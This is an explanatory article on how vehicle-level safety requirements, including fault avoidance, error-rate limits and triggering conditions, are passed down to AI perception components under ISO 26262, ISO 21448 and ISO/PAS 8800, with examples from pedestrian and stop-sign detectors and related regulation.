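# Safety requirements passed down to AI components: fault avoidance, error-rate limits and triggering conditions

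## What kinds of safety requirement are passed down to an AI component?

A safety requirement is something that part of a machine must do, or must never do, for the whole machine to be acceptably safe. Car makers have written such requirements for brakes, steering and control electronics for decades. They now also build trained models into vehicles, mostly to interpret camera, radar and lidar data, and these models need safety requirements too. The developers who train a model do not choose all of its requirements. Other engineers work out how the whole vehicle could injure someone and give each part, including the model, a share in preventing that.

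For road vehicles, the clearest account of this practice is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization that engineers usually cite as ISO/PAS 8800. Two terms recur in this subject. The encompassing system is the larger system that contains the AI, such as the car's driving function. The AI system is the part that contains one or more trained models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

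Take a car whose automatic emergency braking relies on a forward camera. A neural network goes through each image and draws a box around every pedestrian it detects. Other software tracks the boxes from image to image, judges whether the car is about to hit someone, and applies the brakes. Engineers make four demands on the detector:

- Its developers must avoid faults. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a software bug or a flipped memory bit, that can cause an error.
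- It may miss pedestrians, or report pedestrians who are not there, only so often. No detector of this kind gets every image right, so the requirement has to state a rate.
- Its developers must find out which circumstances expose its weaknesses, and write them down.
- It must keep to its permitted rate in the rain, fog, glare and darkness in which the car maker intends the car to drive. Such conditions form part of the operational design domain, or ODD: the roads, weather, light, speeds and other conditions for which the designers built the system.

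These requirements overlap considerably. An error rate and a list of difficult conditions are of little use without each other, because the error rate depends on conditions such as the weather. They still need separate treatment, because a developer can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a detector with no bugs, running on sound hardware, may still miss people at dusk.

### From low sun to a collision

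The terms are easiest to tell apart using the example of a single accident. On a winter afternoon, a woman crosses the road with the low sun behind her. Against the glare she is a dark shape with little contrast, and the network's training images contained few such shapes. The network draws no box around her for a full second, so the tracking software has nothing to pass on, and the car does not brake and hits her.

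Nothing in the car has broken. It left the factory with what engineers call a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can cause danger even when nothing is broken. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the two forms it takes in the standards. Either the requirements are incomplete (for example, they omit pedestrians with the sun behind them), or the technology reaches its limit (the requirements include those pedestrians, but the camera and network cannot meet them). The low sun is the triggering condition, the condition of the scene that activates the insufficiency. The missing box is an AI error, a difference between the AI system's output and the true or specified value. More exactly, it is a false negative, since the detector has missed an object that is there. The failure to brake is the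 dangerous behaviour of the encompassing system, and the collision is the harm.

Now suppose the same woman is there on an overcast afternoon, and the box disappears because a bit flips in the memory that holds the network's weights. This time the cause is a fault. The AI error and its consequences are identical, so nobody could tell from the missing box alone which of the two had happened.

Engineers would call the absent braking in this second version a failure, because the system has stopped doing what its designers intended. Whether the low-sun case is also a failure depends on whose definitions one uses. ISO 26262, the older of the car industry's two main safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or other behaviour that is unintended relative to the design. Koopman and Widen report that ISO 21448 changes the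 definition so that the source of harm is hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, whether or not anything malfunctioned.

The four demands act at different points of this chain. Fault avoidance addresses one kind of cause, and the search for triggering conditions addresses the other. A limit on the error rate applies later in the chain, to the AI error itself, so every pedestrian the detector misses counts towards it, whatever the cause. Rain and fog, when named in a requirement, are in effect triggering conditions that are already well known.

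### Which standard covers which link

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions may come from random hardware faults, like the flipped bit, or from systematic faults, like a programming mistake present in every copy of the software. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard assumes a system will be safe if it implements its design intent perfectly. The low-sun accident is a counterexample. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), addresses such cases. It covers functional insufficiencies, the conditions that trigger them, and misuse that a maker could foresee.

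According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 addresses malfunctions of an AI system by tailoring or extending clauses of ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. It adds a causal model of where these insufficiencies come from and uses that model to derive safety requirements.

| Link in the chain | In the example | Where the rules are |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A flipped bit; a bug in the code that resizes images | ISO 26262, with ISO/PAS 8800 adapting it for AI |
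| Functional insufficiency and triggering condition | Few backlit pedestrians in the training images; low sun | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 extending it for AI |
| AI error | No box around the pedestrian | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Dangerous behaviour of the vehicle, and harm | No braking; a collision | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |

Parts of the same AI system can fall under different safety standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers a pre-processing component that contains no AI, even though it belongs to the AI system. A bug in the resizing code therefore falls under ISO 26262, and a poorly chosen set of training images falls under ISO/PAS 8800.

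Not every use of AI in a car needs ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 together. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on how the vehicle perceives its surroundings through sensors and processing algorithms. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers and ISO 21448 does not. Skoglund and colleagues analyse a similar case, a model that estimates the remaining charge in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, at worst, to a battery that overheats uncontrollably, but the model doesn't use a camera or radar, and they find ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient.

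Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazardous malfunction and label the component QM, for "quality management", if the grade is too low to require any special rigour. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that people in the industry mistake this label for proof that a component has no bearing on safety. Their example, from the chip maker Qualcomm, is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads such as divided highways with clear lane markings, while they remain responsible for the car. An AI perception component checks whether the road qualifies. If the component wrongly accepts a road, the feature switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel when she should be steering.

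Abbaspour and colleagues' ISO 26262 analysis of this unintended activation ended in QM. Their ISO 21448 analysis of the same feature found a hazard that could cause severe injuries, and led to a new requirement that the system use diverse sensing to make sure the car is inside its ODD. To get from the hazard to the requirement, they assume for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk is above the acceptable level. So the example is good evidence that a component can receive a requirement from one standard when it receives none from the other, but not of how often this happens.

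It also shows that the demand about weather and light is incomplete, because a promise to work in stated conditions protects people only if somebody keeps the car within them. Safety engineers have often left that to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that in a driverless vehicle the automation has to do it, and must also respond acceptably when fog or some unforeseen event suddenly takes the car out of its ODD. They consider this part of the definition of safety itself.

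### Why the requirements come from outside

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states, "Hazard analysis and risk analysis are beyond the scope of this document", and assigns both to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. This makes sense because whether a missing box around a pedestrian is dangerous depends on how the rest of the car responds, which the detector's developers cannot determine by studying the detector.

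Developers therefore begin with requirements that others have written. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British standards body BSI, follows ISO/PAS 8800 in calling them safety requirements "allocated to the AI system (from external sources)", or allocated safety requirements for short. ISO/PAS 8800 applies wherever such a requirement can foreseeably be allocated to AI, whether the AI performs the function, as the pedestrian detector does, or serves as a safety mechanism that protects something else.

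The ISO document doesn't give a permitted error rate either. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for it to set detailed process or product requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its AI is safe enough.

This arrangement works only if the vehicle-level engineers supply the AI component's requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle down into error rates and probabilities and assigned them to the AI component. It argues that the existing standards do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and a human takes over on request. If that is right,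 the gap arises before the AI developers' work begins, and they cannot close it by training and testing the model carefully.

### Allocated and refined requirements

Developers can rarely train or test a model against an allocated requirement as written. It is expressed in terms of the road, such as metres and missed objects, whereas developers work with labelled images and scores. They therefore derive refined AI safety requirements, which are more specific and can be built to and measured.

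Hawkins gives an allocated and a refined requirement for a stop-sign detector. The allocated requirement is that the component shall correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. The refined requirement is that the model's mean average precision for stop signs shall be at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that rises as a model finds more of the signs, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately. A developer can compute it in an afternoon from labelled images. The 0.90 cannot be calculated from the 95%, so the developers need to argue that a model meeting the refined requirement will also meet the allocated one.

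According to Hawkins, every refined requirement under ISO/PAS 8800 must have a traceable origin. It can trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or it can address the causes of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. For example, a requirement that the pedestrian detector meet its limit with the sun low behind the pedestrian could originate in the second way, even if nobody at vehicle level had thought of low sun.

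Information about the four demands passes both down to the AI component and up from it. A limit on dangerous errors comes down from the vehicle-level analysis, but knowledge of triggering conditions often starts with the people who test the model, and they have to pass it up. Developers must tell the encompassing system's engineers if the AI system misses its requirements or meets them only for part of the input space (the range of inputs it has to handle).

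### Contributing AI errors

Setting a limit on errors also requires deciding which errors to count, because some AI errors need not endanger anyone. The camera delivers many images a second, so if the network misses the pedestrian in just one, the tracking software can keep track of her from the previous image. If the network misses somebody behind a fence on the far side of the road, the car would not have braked anyway.

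Contributing AI errors are those that can lead, alone or with other events, to dangerous behaviour of the encompassing system. For example, failing to detect a pedestrian in the car's path for a full second can be dangerous on its own, while a shorter gap may do harm only if the radar also misses her. Whether an error contributes therefore depends on the tracker, the radar, the brakes and the speed of the car. The same error may be harmless in one model of car and dangerous in another, which is one more reason why the AI developers cannot set the limit by themselves.

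That is a working definition. The official wording is presumably in clause 6.7.3 of ISO/PAS 8800, "Error classification based on the safety impact", but ISO publishes only the clause's title free of charge. Hawkins reports that the specification requires measures to reduce the risk from contributing AI errors, but does not define the term. A developer who has to show conformity needs the full text of the clause.

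### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published the document in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a type of document it can issue sooner than a full International Standard. The specification is 172 pages long and costs 227 Swiss francs. ISO has listed it as "to be revised" (stage 90.92) since 10 February 2026.

The committee changed its plan within weeks of that date. It had opened two projects to revise the text as a two-part PAS. On 3 March 2026 it received a proposal for a full International Standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, and on 16 March it abandoned the equivalent PAS project, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. ISO registered the new Part 2, on general requirements, in the committee's work programme on 7 October 2026. On the same day the committee registered ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which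 will define the vocabulary and concepts for the whole series. Later parts are to add detail for particular AI methods such as machine learning.

The scope statements describe the causes of dangerous vehicle behaviour differently, which matters for the terms above. The 2024 text covers dangerous behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, while the new series covers dangerous behaviour "due to AI errors". This appears to move the emphasis from the separate causes to the wrong output they all produce, though a scope statement is weak evidence of what the requirements will eventually contain.

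DIN, the German standards body, also lists its project for a companion document, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which began on 2 June 2026 and which ISO plans to number TR 25016. The new series is at stage 20.00, which means only that the project has been registered, so for now developers still work to the 2024 edition.

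## Where do the requirements come from, and who sets them?

An allocated safety requirement starts as a description of how a whole vehicle could hurt somebody, for example by not braking for a pedestrian in its path. The car maker's engineers derive requirements for the pedestrian detector from this hazard, using ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Regulators add their own requirements, which the car maker cannot waive on the basis of its internal analysis. A supplier that builds a detector before it knows which car will use it has to assume what the car maker would have required.

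### Rating the hazard

Under ISO 26262, engineers first write an item definition, which describes what the function does, which parts it consists of and where it operates. They then list the ways the function could malfunction, such as braking too late, too weakly, not at all or for no reason. They combine each malfunction with driving situations, because a car that cannot brake may harm nobody on an empty road but can kill a pedestrian on a crossing in town.

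Engineers give each combination three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in that situation. It does not describe how often the malfunction occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how likely the driver, or anyone else involved, is to prevent the harm.

A table in ISO 26262 turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous the development must be. If the digits of the three ratings add up to 10, the result is ASIL D, the most demanding level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM, and a zero in any rating means that the hazard needs no ASIL.

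The same detector can be subject to different ASILs depending on the car it is in. In a driverless city taxi, a collision at town speeds can be fatal (S3), somebody crosses in front of the car on almost every trip (E4), and the passengers have no brake pedal (C3). The sum is 10, so the hazard is rated ASIL D. In an ordinary car, the detector serves as a backup for a driver who is watching the road. An analyst who believes that nearly all attentive drivers would brake in time might choose C1, which gives ASIL B. A colleague with less faith in drivers might choose C2, which gives ASIL C. The level depends on who else could stop the car and on a judgement about human attention, over which competent people can disagree.

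ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, but for software the ASIL determines only which methods the developers use and how thoroughly they check the result. It therefore doesn't set a permitted rate of missed pedestrians.

For each hazard with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle. For the taxi it could read: "The vehicle shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its path (ASIL D)." Braking for no reason is also a hazard, so it gets its own goal. Hawkins explains that a car that halts for a nonexistent stop sign can cause rear-end collisions and provoke other drivers into overtaking suddenly. The two goals conflict because lowering the confidence at which the network draws a box makes it miss fewer pedestrians but report more who do not exist. The AI team therefore normally receives separate limits on false negatives and false positives,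 and must meet both.

### From the safety goal to the AI system

Next the engineers decide, in two steps, which parts of the car will achieve the goal. In the functional safety concept, they divide the work into detecting the pedestrian, deciding to brake and applying the brakes, without naming a technology. In the technical safety concept, they name the camera, the computer and the network. Mickle and Nelson say in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar by a software vendor and a safety consultancy, that an AI system's requirements can come from either document. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal it serves.

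The requirements given to an AI team depend partly on the design of the rest of the vehicle. The stop-sign component that Hawkins describes has to find signs within 80 metres. Engineers calculate such a distance by assuming a top speed and the car's worst braking on a bad road, then leaving enough room for a comfortable stop. The share of frames in which the component must succeed depends on the camera's frame rate and on how many detections the decision-making software needs before it acts. The component must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that a car staying on the motorway does not obey a sign meant for cars leaving it. Fitting weaker brakes or a slower camera changes the required distance or success rate, even if the network stays the same.

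Hawkins's requirement on false detections shows how easily wording can be ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Presumably this means the component must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, it could also permit a false detection in 99% of them. An AI team that did not take part in the vehicle analysis has only the text to go by, so such ambiguities have to be resolved before training starts.

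### Splitting an ASIL between two channels

ASIL D is hard to reach with a neural network, because much of what ISO 26262 prescribes for software concerns code that people have written and can review. Engineers can ease the burden through ASIL decomposition, in which they assign the same safety requirement to two independent channels and develop each at a lower level. ISO 26262 allows a D requirement to be split into C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Engineers note the original level in brackets, so B(D) means a requirement developed to level B that was split from a D requirement.

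Suppose the taxi has a camera channel with the neural network and a lidar channel that uses conventional software to find any solid object in the road. With a B(D) and B(D) split, the network's developers work to ASIL B. ISO 26262 requires each channel to be able to satisfy the original requirement without the other, so a radar that follows cars well but loses people standing still would not qualify as the second channel. The numerical targets for random hardware faults remain those of ASIL D. Any software that combines the two channels must also meet ASIL D, since an error there defeats both.

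The engineers must also show that the channels are independent, meaning that no single cause can disable both and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other. In conventional electronics, they look for a shared power supply, clock or memory. Machine learning adds less visible connections. Two networks trained on the same images may both fail to recognise a pedestrian with the sun behind her, even if different teams designed them. Fog can weaken a camera and a lidar at the same time without either being faulty. The ISO 26262 analysis of dependent failures covers faults, so two channels could pass it and still both miss an object in the same conditions. Engineers need the ISO 21448 analysis to find these shared weaknesses.

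The split into D and QM can be used only if the conventional channel can detect every relevant pedestrian by itself. The network then needs no ASIL-specific work, which looks attractive for AI, but it is also hardly needed for safety. ISO 21448 still applies to a network labelled QM, as Abbaspour and colleagues showed in their analysis of a hands-free driving feature.

### The route through ISO 21448

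Under ISO 21448, engineers start from a specification of the intended function: what it should do, at which speeds, with which sensors, in which ODD, and what it expects of the driver. They then assume everything works as specified and ask whether someone could still get hurt. "No braking for a pedestrian" comes up again, this time because the network cannot recognise the pedestrian in low sun.

They again judge how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could prevent it, and they must consider that a driver may react late because she has come to trust the system. They do not assign an ASIL. If the risk is not plainly negligible, they set an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk judged tolerable for the whole function, and derive the permitted error rate from it.

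The AI team may therefore receive two kinds of requirement for a single hazard. One has an ASIL, which determines how carefully the team must develop the detector. The other limits the detector's errors under stated conditions. Even if the team follows every method for ASIL D, it still has to show that the detector misses few enough people.

The two teams also exchange information throughout the work. Mickle and Nelson, adapting a table in ISO/PAS 8800, show that the ISO 21448 specification gives the AI team its interfaces, the required functionality, the allocated requirements and a description of the situations to be handled. The later hazard evaluation can add triggering conditions. In return, the AI team supplies the triggering conditions and insufficiencies it has found, and evidence about which requirements it has met.

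### What the AI team must receive

In ISO/PAS 8800, the AI system definition contains the inputs to the AI team's work. Mickle and Nelson list the definition's contents, and the table shows how that list applies to the pedestrian detector.

| Content of the definition | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements allocated to the AI system | Limits on missed and falsely reported pedestrians, with the ASIL |
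| Input space definition | Town streets by day and night, in rain and fog; colour images of a fixed size |
| Functional requirements | A box and a label for every person in every image |
| Impacted stakeholders | Pedestrians, passengers, people in the car behind |
| Interfaces with the encompassing system, including the ASIL capability of the inputs | Image format, timing, and the level to which the camera's data stream was developed |
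| Interfaces to the environment, if there are any | Light that reaches the camera through the windscreen |

The input space has separate descriptions for situations and data, which Hawkins calls semantic and syntactic. The semantic description covers the world in which the vehicle must operate safely, including features such as a foggy street, and he writes it in the format of ISO 34503, a standard for specifying ODDs. The syntactic description covers the incoming data, including the size and resolution of the images. Engineers complete both descriptions in stages, because they learn only during development which features of the street affect the detector's output.

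ASIL capability is the highest ASIL that an input is fit to support. It matters because the network cannot detect whether a camera has delivered a faithful image. If the image stream meets only ASIL B, the detector's output can hardly support an ASIL D requirement by itself, however good the training was. The car maker then has to improve the stream, add a second channel or have the system check the images. In Hawkins's design, the pre-processing software can reject an image that is too dark or noisy or shows signs of dead pixels, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. Such a check also lets the AI developers assume that the images reaching the network have certain minimum qualities.

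### Tracing and justifying each refined requirement

The AI developers write their refined requirements from this material. ISO/PAS 8800 requires each one to have a traceable origin and a justification that it is reasonable, either because it helps to achieve an allocated requirement or because it prevents or reduces a functional insufficiency. Mickle and Nelson stress that, in addition to the link, the developers need evidence that the new requirement addresses what it links to.

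Hawkins's own example shows that linking a refined requirement to an allocated one is far from justifying it. He traces one refined requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, to three allocated ones: detecting signs, avoiding false detections, and locating signs to within 1.2 metres. The score measures position by the overlap between the network's box and the correct box in the image, whereas the allocated requirement is in metres on the road. An error of a few pixels may barely shift the estimated position of a nearby sign but put a distant one in the wrong lane. The developers therefore have to calculate distances from the video images and show that the overlap they accept corresponds to the permitted 1.2 metres. Without this step, a model can reach 0.90 and still misplace signs, even if the trace is complete.

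Refined requirements can come from sources other than a hazard analysis. Mickle and Nelson trace some to general properties of AI systems, such as robustness or explainability, and others to weaknesses in the data or design, or to experience in the field. Their examples include regional privacy law, which may restrict which street images developers can keep, and someone sticking tape on a stop sign to fool the network. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves cybersecurity to other standards, but the AI team still has to consider such attacks when it writes its requirements.

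Traceability is useful mainly when something changes. If the car maker raises the taxi's top speed, the team can follow the links from the new stopping distance to the detection range, and then to the images and tests that depended on the old range. Without these links, the team would have to repeat everything or guess what to redo.

### Suppliers who build before the vehicle is known

Much of this depends on a car maker who has finished the analysis and can hand over the result, and often there isn't one yet. A company that sells camera systems to several car makers has to train its detector years before it knows which vehicles will use it.

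ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes how customers will use the element, writes the safety requirements that this use would probably create, and develops the product to meet them. For the detector, the supplier might assume a requirement of ASIL B, along with a range, mounting height and top speed. When a car maker later adopts the product, its engineers compare the supplier's documented assumptions with the requirements from their own analysis. If these don't match, the supplier or the car maker has to change something, or they have to show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

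For a machine-learned component, the assumptions extend to the data, where a mismatch is harder to notice than a wrong voltage. Hawkins's use case illustrates the problem, though he does not present it as an out-of-context development. His developers take a network from an autonomous truck and retrain it for a different vehicle on British roads, using about 52,000 images taken on German roads with a different camera. He justifies reusing the truck's weights on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar enough to make them a good starting point, and reusing the images on the grounds that the cameras have comparable characteristics and identical resolution. The developers also remove the German signs that British roads do not have.

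Removing German signs from the dataset fixes only half of the mismatch, because it does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, so the requirements in the example may still hold. But if a supplier relied on such a dataset and promised to cover all British signs, its assumption would fail as soon as a customer checked it.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objected that the standards don't explain how to break vehicle-level risk down into error rates for the AI component. This probably affects suppliers first, because they need an error-rate figure before there is a vehicle to derive it from.

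### Regulation as a source

Some requirements on the vehicle come from the law. Regulators seldom mention the AI component. They state what the vehicle must do or what its maker must prove, and engineers derive the detector's requirements from that. How much they have to derive varies widely.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, gives figures that a safety engineer can turn almost directly into requirements for a detector. It applies to systems that drive a car within its lane on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. A person can still walk onto such a road, so the original 2020 text, written for speeds up to 60 km/h, requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. It also requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, which a car at 60 km/h covers in a little under three seconds. Amendments in 2022 raised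 the maximum permitted speed to 130 km/h.

The UN's new global rules on fully automated driving leave far more to the manufacturer. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted them in two votes on 24 June 2026, as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The first falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The second falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

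Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations depositary notice (2026), the organisation received the text on 28 July, and the regulation counts as adopted six months later unless enough countries object. That agrees with an official's forecast of January 2027, given to the news agency AFP. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would apply in about a month, which was too early.

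The new rules require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer does this with an audited safety management system and a safety case, a documented set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority or designated assessor reviews. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

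Nobody has defined exactly how good a competent and careful driver is at noticing a pedestrian at dusk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the comparison with such a driver, with no single approach presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore both be right to set different error limits for their detectors under the same regulation. The approach suits a fast-changing technology, but it relies heavily on the assessor, who has to judge the reasoning behind the limit as well as the test results.

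The new UN rules apply to the driverless taxi and not to the ordinary car with emergency braking, since they exclude assisted driving. In the United States that car comes under a much more concrete rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, set out its main demands for new cars and light trucks:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
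- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

At 45 mph a car travels about 20 metres a second, so a detector that misses someone for a full second leaves the car about 20 metres less in which to stop. Car makers can also no longer leave darkness out of the ODD to make the task easier. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made minor amendments to the rule in November 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the test with a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction.

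The compliance dates may still change. Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The title of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision, but the proposal is open for comment and the 2029 deadline still stands. In April 2026, Harris and colleagues wrote that an industry lawsuit against the rule had been on hold since February 2025.

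NHTSA justifies the delay by citing preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, in which current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no figures, so we cannot tell how far short they fell. The agency also wants data on false braking, which involves the same conflict between safety goals that the car maker's engineers face. A road-safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group also finds it odd that the government is meanwhile speeding up the introduction of autonomous vehicles that depend on automatic braking.

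The delay shows that a legal requirement can exceed what current systems reliably deliver. A car maker that falls short can build a better system, ask the regulator for more time, or not sell the car, but it cannot lower the requirement by redoing its hazard analysis.

### Aviation and general functional safety

Aircraft makers also pass requirements down from the whole machine. Their safety engineers ask what would happen if a function failed and classify the effect, from catastrophic to none. The classification leads to a development assurance level from A, the most demanding, to E. The engineers consider the crew's ability to cope when they classify the effect, so controllability gets no separate rating. They do not lower the level based on exposure to everyday situations, as carmakers can.

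Aviation also permits a kind of decomposition. Where a failure would be catastrophic, two independent parts may both be at level B instead of one at level A. If one of them is at A, the other may be lower, but normally not below C. Aviation has no equivalent of the car industry's split into D and QM, so a neural network in such a function would still have to meet assurance requirements even if it were paired with a conventional component.

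Assurance levels were designed for software whose behaviour people write out as instructions. The behaviour of a learned component is determined essentially by data, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF. They count the difficulty of specifying what such a component should do among the main obstacles to certification. The aircraft analysis can still assign level B to a pedestrian detector on an airport vehicle or a runway detector in a cockpit, but it is not settled what the developers must then do to meet that level.

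EASA, the European aviation regulator, addressed this in a concept paper, whose second issue (March 2024) covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft products with machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025, so the car industry had a published specification for AI components before aviation did, though aviation has stricter rules about the level such a component must reach.

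For machines in general, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, again based on a hazard analysis of the whole machine. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI in functional safety and classifies each application by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes what the AI does, for example whether it can make decisions within a safety function or only affects one indirectly. The technology class describes how far existing safety standards can be applied to the AI technique. Those standards suffice for Class I, and ISO notes that ISO 26262 alone is enough for some AI in cars. A deep network that detects pedestrians would be hard to place in Class I.

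ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the ideas in TR 5469 but does not explicitly use its classes or usage levels. The usage levels can still help engineers work out which safety requirements to place on the AI.

Mickle and Nelson expect a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to replace the report. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, so makers of robots or factory machines would have rules to conform to instead of only advice.

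## What does fault avoidance mean for a component that learns its behaviour?

The ASIL that a pedestrian detector inherits determines how hard its developers must work to keep faults out of it. ISO 26262 sets out how to do this for electronics and for code that people write. A trained network runs on electronics, and ordinary code feeds it images, but its response to an image depends on millions of numbers set by training. The standard's methods therefore cover most parts of an AI system, but only partly cover the network that recognises pedestrians.

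### Systematic faults and random hardware faults

A systematic fault, such as a programming mistake, is present in every copy of a part, so every car with that part goes wrong in the same way in the same circumstances. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, explains that basic redundancy does not help because both copies behave in the same faulty way. ISO 26262 therefore requires developers to avoid such faults through careful specification, review and testing.

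Random hardware faults occur even in well-designed parts, for example when a connection wears out or radiation flips a bit in memory. Engineers can't predict which car will have such a fault, but they can estimate how often these faults occur across many cars. ISO 26262 limits the rate of these faults and requires mechanisms that detect them.

Engineers measure the rate in FIT, or failures in time, where 1 FIT is one fault in a billion hours. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives targets of 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. Ten FIT is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 driverless taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would drive that many hours in a little under three years. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the same rates in a rough comparison of industries, and gives about one failure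 in a million hours for ASIL A.

All the hardware that a safety goal depends on shares this allowance. If the taxi's computer uses 3 of the 10 FIT, 7 remain for the camera, the wiring and the brake electronics.

Detection has its own measures. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering with assurance cases, gives the formula for the single-point fault metric:

SPFM = 1 − (λ_SPF + λ_RF) / λ

Here λ is the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware, λ_SPF is the rate of faults that can violate the safety goal directly, and λ_RF is the rate of faults that a safety mechanism fails to catch. Suppose the computer has a total fault rate of 500 FIT, and 50 of those are dangerous faults that nothing catches. The metric is then 1 − 50/500, or 90%. That computer would meet the 90% target that *ACCESS* uses as an example, but its 50 FIT of uncaught dangerous faults would be five times the ASIL D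 limit of 10 FIT, so engineers have to check both figures. A second metric covers latent faults, which no safety mechanism detects and no driver notices, such as a broken memory checker that does no harm until a bit flips.

### Seven places for a fault

Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that established software methods suit the platforms on which a model is trained and run, but are poorly suited to preventing or finding errors that come from the limits of the trained model itself, such as those caused by a lack of suitable training data. The table applies this distinction to the pedestrian detector.

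| Part | Example of a fault | Do the usual methods apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing code | It swaps the red and blue channels | Yes |
| Inference engine, the program that runs the network in the car | It reads the wrong area of memory | Yes, although the team may have to justify using code that others wrote |
| Stored weights | A bit flips; someone installs an old version | Yes: memory protection for the first, version control for the second |
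| Chip | A multiplier circuit breaks | Yes: limits on the fault rate, and detection |
| Training code | It mirrors an image but not the boxes in it | Mostly, but the code never runs in the car, so the team treats it as a tool |
| Training and test data | Labels are missing for people in wheelchairs | No, the data need their own requirements and checks |
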